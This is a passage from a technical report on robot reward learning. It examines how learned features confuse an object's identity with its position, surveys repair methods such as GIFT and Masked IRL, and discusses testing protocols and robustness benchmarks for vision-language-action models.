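The next test used objects that were likely to cause mistakes. Some had similar names, such as a toothbrush and a paintbrush, and some looked alike, such as a broomstick and a paintbrush. Others belonged to several groups, such as a metal paintbrush, which can go with a screwdriver as a metal item or with a pencil as an art supply. GIFT matched fewer irrelevant objects and overlooked fewer relevant ones than methods that compared pictures or descriptions. Without an intent, the language model overlooked many relevant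 objects.

Matching by pictures or descriptions needs a threshold for how similar two objects must be. The researchers gave these methods an advantage by also testing the threshold that worked best on the test objects, but the errors remained. Suppose a person packing for an art class wants the paintbrush matched with modelling clay but not with a toothbrush. If the paintbrush has a similarity of 0.4 to the clay and 0.8 to the toothbrush, any threshold low enough to include the clay also includes the toothbrush.

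In tests on a real arm, the robot chose between paths that each handled a different new object. The project page shows what each method chose:

| Method | To pack with the art supplies | To store with the valuables |
|---|---|---|
| GIFT | Modelling clay | iPhone |
| Similar appearance | Dish scrubber | Paper ring |
| Similar description | Toothbrush | Digital clock |
| Language model without an intent | Salt shaker | Hand sanitiser |

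When the intent changed to packing reading material, GIFT chose a notebook and ignored the art supply. These tests concern which object to pick up, and the arm did not have to carry anything past an object it should avoid.

The evidence that the model infers intents correctly is weaker. The researchers gave it three pairs of paths and measured how closely its wording matched the true intent. Its wording scored higher than a generic sentence, such as one saying that the person prefers to move objects. This is a weak test, because "keep drinks away from laptops" would probably also score higher than the generic sentence.

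### What the error bound covers

In an appendix, Amin and colleagues derive a limit on how much the swap of names can change the reward of a path:

|R(f(ξ′)) − R(ξ′)| ≤ L · Σ (1 − K)

K is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between a new state and the training state that replaces it. The sum runs over the path. L limits how fast the reward can change as similarity falls. With L = 2 and a path of 20 states, each with a similarity of 0.95, the change in reward is at most 2 × 20 × 0.05 = 2.

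The derivation assumes that the learned reward gives nearly equal values to states that are similar under the intent. Under this assumption, if the tablet and the laptop have a similarity of 1, the old reward must already treat them identically, which would make the swap unnecessary. The right-hand side of the comparison, R(ξ′), is also the old reward applied directly to unfamiliar objects. GIFT is meant to replace this value because it may be arbitrary.

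The limit therefore does not measure how far the new reward is from what the person wants. A wrong intent can give every match a similarity of 1, which makes the limit zero even though the robot carries coffee over a paperback.

### The vase on the laptop

If the vase stood on the laptop in every demonstration, the distances cannot show which object mattered, but the language model can still use the objects' names. It would probably propose that the person wants to keep liquids away from electronics, which is wrong if the person was protecting the vase.

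Even the right guess would not fix the reward, because GIFT changes only the names of objects. The demonstrations don't determine how the robot divides the weight between the laptop and the vase. Suppose it gives each half, passing close to the laptop adds 4 to the laptop feature, and a detour carries a penalty of 3. With the full weight on the laptop, passing close would carry a penalty of 4 and the robot would take the detour, but with half the weight the penalty is only 2, so it carries the coffee close to the laptop.

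The robot's behavior near the vase depends on how the model interprets its instructions, which are to match each object to its known counterpart but also to mark anything irrelevant to the intent as a distractor. If the model matches the vase to the known vase, the robot keeps avoiding it unnecessarily. If the model marks it as a distractor, the robot stops avoiding it, but the laptop still has only half its weight in the reward. To correct that weight, the robot would need the intent earlier, while it is learning the reward.

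### Restricting what the reward may depend on

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language at that earlier stage. The person gives a demonstration and an instruction, such as "stay away from the laptop". A language model reads the instruction and a description of the state, then returns a mask, which is a list with a 1 for each number in the state that matters and a 0 for each one that does not.

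In their experiments, the state consisted of 19 numbers: 3 for the position of the robot's hand, 9 for its orientation, 3 each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and 1 for the height of the table. A correct mask for the laptop instruction keeps the positions of the hand and the laptop and rejects the other 13 numbers. These include the hand's orientation, one of the extra inputs that spoiled the moved-laptop feature in the experiments by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues.

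During training, the program adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to one rejected number at a time and penalises any change in the reward:

L_mask = Σ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

mⱼ is the mask's entry for number j, s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with that number changed, and the sum runs over all numbers and all states in the demonstrations. The program multiplies this penalty by a constant and adds it to the ordinary loss for fitting the demonstrations.

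The single network unit from the second section shows what this does for an object that never moves. Give the unit the left-right coordinates of both the laptop and the vase, so that z = x + v_L · x_L + v_V · x_V + b, and let both objects stay at 0.40. Each of these versions is zero when the hand is above the laptop, as the lessons require. If the mask rejects the vase, the average penalties are:

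| The unit follows | v_L | v_V | b | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The vase | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The spot | 0 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 |

With the mask, training steers the reward away from using the vase's position, even though nobody ever moved the vase. The mask allows the reward to use the laptop's position but doesn't force it to, so a reward based on the spot beneath the laptop still fits the lessons equally well. The laptop therefore still has to move during the lessons to separate the two. If the preference is about a place, such as the end of the table where a child sits, the designer can mask out every object's position and keep only the hand's.

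Zeroing the rejected numbers is simpler, but a mistake in the mask then hides information the robot needs. With the penalty, the network can still use a wrongly rejected number if the demonstrations support its use strongly enough. In the experiments, zeroing worked well with perfect masks and poorly with masks from the language model.

### How reliable the masks were

Hwang and colleagues tested the method with an arm that hands a mug to a person. Each simulated person could want the mug close to or far from the table, the laptop, their body and their face, and could care about its angle. They could also be indifferent to any of these. The researchers generated paths in 20 arrangements and tested the learned rewards on paths in new arrangements. The baseline, which received the instruction as an extra input but had no mask, was up to 15 per cent less accurate and needed up to 4.7 times as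 many demonstrations to reach the same accuracy.

When the instructions were clear and described a single feature, the masks kept every relevant number. But about a fifth of the numbers they kept were irrelevant, so the robot could still learn some accidental associations. For example, if the masks kept the vase's coordinates, the penalty would not discourage the robot from following the vase.

People also give incomplete instructions, such as "stay away" or "table". For these, another language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and suggests what the person meant. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4 per cent of the time. The share of relevant numbers among those the mask kept rose from 53 to 71 per cent, though the mask kept 88 per cent of all relevant numbers, down from 91. When the vase is on the laptop, comparing paths does not help, because the demonstration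 avoids both objects equally. The model can return several suggestions, but it averaged only 1.12 in a scene where the objects stood apart.

For the real arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences in 12 arrangements. The researchers used each learned reward to choose a path for preferences it had not been trained on, then measured how much worse that path was than the best one available. This loss was 44.8 per cent lower than the baseline's with masks from the language model, and 59.4 per cent lower with perfect masks.

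None of these tests included an object that always accompanied the laptop. Each of the 19 numbers has a fixed meaning, so the network has no input for a tablet. A designer could use GIFT to assign the laptop's role to the tablet, then enter the tablet's coordinates in place of the laptop's.

### Robots that see only images

Some robots have only camera images, without object names or coordinates. A network called an encoder turns each image into a shorter list of numbers, which replaces the features. Developers usually train the encoder on large collections of pictures unrelated to the owner's preferences. Its numbers may therefore depend on the colour of the table or the shape of the robot's arm as much as on the distance between a cup and a laptop.

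Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, adjust the encoder to a person's preferences. The person ranks three videos of the task, and the program concludes that the best video should resemble the second best more than the worst. It uses this probability, where d is the distance between two videos as the encoder represents them:

P = exp(−d(best, second)) / (exp(−d(best, second)) + exp(−d(best, worst)))

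If the distances are 1 and 3, the probability is 0.88. Training changes the encoder to make the person's rankings as probable as possible.

The program measures the distance between two videos by pairing their frames so that the total difference is as low as possible, a calculation known as optimal transport. If each video has two frames and the encoder reduces each frame to a single number, one video might become 0 and 4 and the other 1 and 3. Pairing 0 with 1 and 4 with 3 gives an average difference of 1, while the other pairing gives 3, so the distance is 1. The same calculation provides the robot's reward, which is higher the closer its frames are to those of a video the person liked. All the person's rankings are used to train the encoder, and no separate reward network has to learn from them.

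In one of the paper's simulations, the researchers added cubes and distracting colours to a table where the robot had to push two rectangular blocks together. The robot succeeded in about 65 per cent of attempts, about as often as with the true reward, while the other methods succeeded in about 10 per cent or fewer. But this was a separate task with its own preference, so it tests whether the encoder can ignore clutter, not whether it can handle clutter that appears after the lessons.

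The other change, a new robot arm, did come after the lessons. The encoder learned from videos of one model of arm, and the researchers then used its reward to train a different one. The reward's rank correlation with the true reward was 0.47 on the new arm, compared with 0.59 on the original. A network that learned the reward directly from the same rankings reached only 0.31 on the new arm. In pictures of what each network responded to, the directly trained one reacted strongly to the robot's arm and the background, which may explain its lower score. The objects and the task stayed the same, so the test gives little evidence about what would happen with a laptop in a new place.

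A simulated person gave all the rankings in 2023. The successor, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, used real rankings, 20 for each of three tasks on a real arm. The program used the resulting reward to rank 200 more pairs by itself, and retrained the robot's existing behaviour on them. The researchers then put the objects and the robot in 15 random configurations and recorded how often the robot acted as the person wanted:

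| Task | Before | Reward learned directly | Adjusted encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Put a fork in a bowl, held by its handle | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Pick up a bag of crisps by its edge | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Random configurations make this a better test of moved objects than the change of arm. However, the videos the person ranked also came from random configurations, so the test positions were new but not unusual. All three preferences concern how to grip an object, so the robot must find the object wherever it is, whereas a robot carrying coffee can finish its task while ignoring the laptop.

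When the laptop moves, the path that best matches the videos the person liked depends on what the encoder represents. If it represents the distance between the cup and the laptop, a path that keeps a safe distance still resembles those videos. An encoder that represents the cup's position in the image instead will match the old path best, even though that path may now run over the laptop. As with coordinates, the rankings can distinguish the two encoders only if the laptop's position differs between videos.

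## Testing a feature in arrangements it has not met

Before a robot carries real coffee with a new or repaired feature, somebody should check which object the feature follows. If the feature takes coordinates as input, the check doesn't require a robot. The tester enters a position for the hand and one for each object, then reads the feature's value. Checking a feature that takes camera images is more work because each arrangement needs a real or simulated scene.

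### Moving one object at a time

The tester should keep the hand in place and move only the objects, so that any change in the value comes from the objects. The test below uses the laptop and vase from the second section, which stood together at (0.40, 0.00) during the lessons. The last column gives the higher of the laptop and vase values, for a person who worries about both objects.

| Step | End effector | Laptop | Vase | Spot | Laptop or vase |
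|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing moved | (0.40, 0.10) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2. Laptop to (0.00, 0.40) | (0.40, 0.10) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3. Laptop back, vase to (0.00, −0.40) | (0.40, 0.10) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4. Laptop to (0.00, 0.40) as well | (0.40, 0.10) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5. Only the hand moves | (0.10, 0.40) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 6. Laptop and vase swap places | (0.10, 0.40) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
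| 7. Vase removed | (0.10, 0.40) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Step 4 is necessary because the last two columns are identical until then. A tester who always puts one object back before moving the other cannot tell a feature tied to the spot from one that protects both objects.

Step 5 checks that the value is high near the laptop's new position, not just low near the old one. A network that returns 0 in every unfamiliar arrangement would match the laptop column in steps 2 and 4 but fail in steps 3 and 5.

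Swapping the two objects changes only which object is in which place, and the same two places stay occupied. A feature that responds to any object, regardless of which one it is, therefore has the same value before and after the swap.

Removing an object is a problem for a network with a fixed list of inputs, because the tester must still enter a position for the missing object. Zeros would put a missing vase at (0.00, 0.00), which is a real place on the table. A position far outside the room avoids this, but the network may never have received such numbers, so its output could be anything. The relational model of Ngui and colleagues avoids the problem because the program can leave the vase out of the sum.

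Values between those in the table indicate a mixture of candidates. For example, an equal average of the laptop and vase candidates returns 0.1 in step 2. The function laptop + ½ (vase − spot), which fitted two arrangements in the second section, passes steps 1 and 2 but returns 0.1 instead of 0.2 in step 3. Training may put the feature on another scale, so the tester should compare each value with the one from step 1.

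Testing one hand position per step is not enough, because a feature can be right on one side of the laptop and wrong on the other. Eight directions at three distances give 24 hand positions per step, or 168 values over the seven steps, which a computer can calculate almost immediately. Some of the laptop's test positions should lie between those used in the lessons and others beyond them, and the results for each group should be reported separately.

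A repaired feature needs a third laptop position, because a repair that merely added a second high region would pass at the first two.

### Planning whole paths

Correct values don't guarantee a good path, because the feature's weight may be too small or the planner may fail. The tester should therefore also have the robot plan some movements, in a simulator or with an empty cup. With the laptop at (0.00, 0.40) and the vase at (0.00, −0.40), three routes separate the candidates:

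| Start and goal | The straight line crosses | Laptop | Vase | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.40, 0.40) to (0.40, 0.40) | The laptop | Detour | Straight | Straight |
| (−0.40, −0.40) to (0.40, −0.40) | The vase | Straight | Detour | Straight |
| (0.40, −0.40) to (0.40, 0.40) | The old spot | Straight | Straight | Detour |

If the feature passed the first test but the robot still takes the straight line every time, the weight is probably too small. Detours on all three routes suggest a mixture or a region that is much too wide.

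### How a low average error can hide the fault

Researchers usually condense such tests into a single number, often the mean squared error over many states. Suppose the laptop has moved, and a tester samples 1,000 hand positions spread evenly over the table. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the true value be 0.2 at the 20 positions near the laptop and 0 everywhere else. Another 20 positions are near the laptop's old spot. Three faulty features then have these errors:

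| Feature | Error over all positions | Error near the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 near the old spot, 0 elsewhere | 0.0016 | 0.04 |
| 0 everywhere | 0.0008 | 0.04 |
| Correct, but 0.05 too high everywhere | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The feature that never responds to anything has the lowest overall error, while the only feature that would keep coffee away from the laptop has the highest.

Dividing a feature's error by that of an untrained network, as Bobu and colleagues do, doesn't reveal that the feature is stuck at the object's old position. If the untrained network's error were 0.1, the stuck feature would score 0.016, which looks excellent. Sampling everywhere the arm can reach, as they also do, dilutes an error confined to a small region. Reporting the error near each object separately solves this.

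### What the other measures miss

Precision is the share of the states a feature marks as dangerous that are dangerous, and recall is the share of the dangerous states that it marks. Both are zero for the feature stuck at the old spot, so they reveal a fault that did not show in the average error. Ngui and colleagues combine precision and recall over all thresholds as the area under a curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. But this score depends only on the order in which the feature ranks the states. A feature with a radius of 0.6 metres instead of 0.3 still ranks every dangerous state above every safe one and scores 1, although the robot now avoids an area four times as large.

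Rank correlation also doesn't depend on the size of the values, and it gives harmless states the same weight as dangerous ones. Suppose 1,000 states all have different true values, and a feature ranks 980 of them in the right order but puts the 20 most dangerous at the safe end. The Spearman correlation is still 0.88.

The pairwise win rate of Amin and colleagues, which counts a tie as half a correct choice, depends on which pairs of paths the tester includes. Suppose that in 10 of 250 pairs, one path passes over the moved laptop and the other avoids it, but the misplaced feature gives both the same score. If the robot judges the other 240 pairs correctly, its win rate is 98 per cent. A planner will still choose the path over the laptop whenever that path is shorter.

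The true cost of the planned path comes closest to what an owner cares about. The robot plans with its learned cost, and the tester scores the path with the true one. On the straight route over the laptop, with one point every 10 centimetres, the true laptop feature adds up to 0.9, while a wide enough detour scores 0. But if only 4 in 100 randomly chosen routes cross the laptop, the average excess is just 0.036. The tester should therefore include routes that cross each object and report the worst result as well as the average. This measure also requires the true cost, which is easy to know in a simulation but difficult to know in somebody's home.

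*Robots That Know What to Ask* uses a similar score, based on the 20 paths that the learned reward ranks highest, but these come from a fixed test set of about 10,000 paths, all smooth variations on the shortest route. A planner can search beyond such a set and may find a path that scores well because of an error in the reward that no path in the set reveals.

### How the published tests compare

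The studies of teaching, repairing and transferring features differ in almost every respect:

| Study | Objects | Changed for the test | Arm | Teacher | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bobu and colleagues, moved laptop | Laptop | Its position | Real | An expert | An untrained network |
| Ngui and colleagues, laptop beside a cup | Laptop and cup | The laptop's position | Virtual | The researchers | Feature Expansive Reward Learning |
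| Lourenço and colleagues | Laptop and vase | The laptop's position | Simulated | A user with a cursor | Nothing |
| Amin and colleagues | More than 50 | Objects and positions together | Simulated, then real | Simulated and real demonstrations | Three other ways of matching objects |
| *Masked IRL* | Laptop, person and table | Arrangements | Simulated, then real | Simulated people, then two experts | The same instruction without a mask |
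| *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* | Cup, fork and bowl, bag of crisps | Random configurations | Real | People ranking videos | A reward learned directly |
| *Robots That Know What to Ask* | Laptop and person, later four distractors | Start and goal | Simulated, then real | Simulated people, then 12 volunteers | Questions about random features |

The studies in the first three rows are closest to the laptop problem, but they support only the claim that varied lessons, environment edits and the calculation with displacements can each work in a simple scene. None of them measured the true cost of a path planned after the laptop had moved, and none had ordinary users teach with objects in several positions.

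The other studies have more objects, more people and more work on real robot arms. But in two of them, *Robots That Know What to Ask* and the study by Amin and colleagues, the features were formulas and could not follow the wrong object. The scores are also on different scales. A designer choosing between environment edits and shifting the old feature won't find a study that compares them.

### Large robot models on a rearranged table

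All these robots learned from a few lessons at one table. A model trained on many scenes might not confuse an object with its position, because its training data could show laptops in many places. The best-known models of this kind are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They learn mostly by imitating demonstrations.

Researchers often test models that control robots on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks by amounts too small to see. They therefore changed the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings, and tested OpenVLA, pi0 and pi0.5, three models that had each succeeded in more than 90 per cent of attempts on the standard tasks. When they moved the objects, the success rates of OpenVLA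 and pi0 on the libero-goal group of tasks fell to zero, and that of pi0.5 fell to 38 per cent.

Some of their trials resemble the steps at the beginning of this section. In one task, the robot should put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket:

- When the researchers moved the target object slightly, the hand went towards its old position.
- When they removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper on air where the bottle usually stood.
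- When they put alphabet soup in its place, the robot picked up the soup.
- When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the movement hardly changed.

Removing the bottle is the most informative of these trials, because a robot that still reaches for it is guided by the place or by the rest of the scene. Failure to grasp a moved bottle is harder to interpret, since the robot may simply lack the skill to reach the new place. Zhou and colleagues also measured how far an object could move before the models failed. OpenVLA and pi0 failed completely beyond 0.2 simulator units, and pi0.5 beyond roughly 0.4.

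Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found smaller losses with ten models and seven kinds of change. Their "layout" condition adds distracting objects, moves the target, or does both. The success rates of five of the models, in per cent, were:

| Model | Undisturbed | New layout | New camera position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 31.6 | 1.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 77.1 | 59.7 |
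| pi0 | 94.2 | 70.4 | 15.8 |
| pi0-fast | 85.5 | 70.3 | 66.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 34.3 | 4.3 |

Across all ten models, a new layout lowered success by about 30 percentage points on average, and a new camera position by about 62. When Fei and colleagues tested the two parts of the layout condition separately, five models lost little from distracting objects but much more when the target moved. They conclude that these models had learned where the target stands rather than what it is. The distractors may also explain part of the difference from Zhou and colleagues' results, since averaging an easy change with a hard one gives a smaller drop than the hard change alone.

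A second camera on the robot's wrist made little difference to this problem. OpenVLA-OFT lost 20 points in new layouts with the wrist camera and 23 without it, although the wrist camera halved the loss from moving the main camera.

Two changes can also do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. Fei and colleagues measure this among the successful attempts, by comparing how often both changes were present with what their separate frequencies would predict:

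Δ = P(A and B | success) − P(A | success) · P(B | success)

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 per cent of undisturbed attempts, 70 per cent with the laptop moved, and 70 per cent with the lamp off. If the changes did not interact, it would succeed in about 54 per cent of attempts with both changes. If it succeeds in only 30 per cent, Δ is −0.03, and a tester who made one change at a time would have overestimated its success rate with both.

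### Why a failed imitation is weaker evidence about a feature

A policy that imitates demonstrations has no separate cost function, so it has no laptop feature to inspect or feature weight to correct. When it reaches for the wrong place, the cause may be how it processes images, the movements it was trained on, or the goal it has learned. These failures show that large-scale training doesn't by itself prevent a robot from using an object's position in place of its identity, but they don't measure how often a learned cost function would lead to the same mistake.

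Zhou and colleagues tested versions of OpenVLA that had also been trained on the LIBERO tasks, where the arrangement of objects is nearly fixed. That training may have erased or overridden any knowledge of objects the model had gained from earlier, more varied training. An owner who gives a robot its final lessons at a single table could cause the same problem, even if the robot has already trained at many others.

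Like the gripping tasks in the previous section, the benchmarks leave out objects that the robot only has to avoid. An attempt succeeds if the task is complete at the end, whatever the arm passed over on the way. A high score after rearrangement is therefore little evidence that the robot keeps away from anything.

### Results that point the other way

Newer models' success rates fall less when the layout changes. In the *LIBERO-Plus* results listed in *ΔWAM* (2026), pi0.5's success rate falls only from 96.9 to 85.7 per cent in new layouts. Zhou and colleagues attribute pi0.5's advantage on their own tests to its larger architecture and more diverse training data. Fei and colleagues also report that models with more varied training were more robust.

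The results do not fully support the second claim. Fei and colleagues cite pi0 as an example of a model trained on varied data, yet it lost 87.6 points when the arm started in a different posture, more than any of the other nine models. In new layouts it lost slightly more than OpenVLA-OFT. The models also differ in design, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the training data.

Part of the apparent progress depends on how a laboratory runs the test. *ΔWAM* gives two sets of results for pi0. In new layouts, pi0 loses 25 points in one set and 15 in a rerun, which is not far from pi0.5's loss of 11. The two sets differ even more with a new camera position, where pi0 succeeds 13.8 per cent of the time in one and 61.0 per cent in the other. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) removes some of this uncertainty by comparing each policy with its own undisturbed performance in the same test software.

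*ΔWAM* also describes a way to improve robustness without large-scale training on robot data. Its model learns to predict what the camera will see next as well as how to move. For each demonstrated movement, the program makes eight slight variations and uses another model to predict their results. It then gives extra weight to prediction errors in the aspects of the scene that depend on the robot's action. On *LIBERO-Plus*, this raised average success to 87.8 per cent, from 51.5 per cent for the earlier method it builds on. On a benchmark with two-armed robots, the gain was smaller, from 72.7 to 79.3 per cent.

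This approach may help less with an object that the robot only has to avoid. It gives extra weight to errors about the cup, because the cup moves with the hand, but not to errors about an untouched laptop, which looks the same whichever way the hand goes.

General reward models, which score a video of a robot against a written task, are closer to the learned features in this report because they return a number that a tester can read. The steps at the beginning of this section apply to them with small changes. The tester renders the same arm movement several times, with the laptop and the vase in different places, and checks whether the score falls only when the cup passes over the laptop. The instruction has to mention the laptop, because if the task is only to move the cup to the other side, passing over the laptop should not lower the score.
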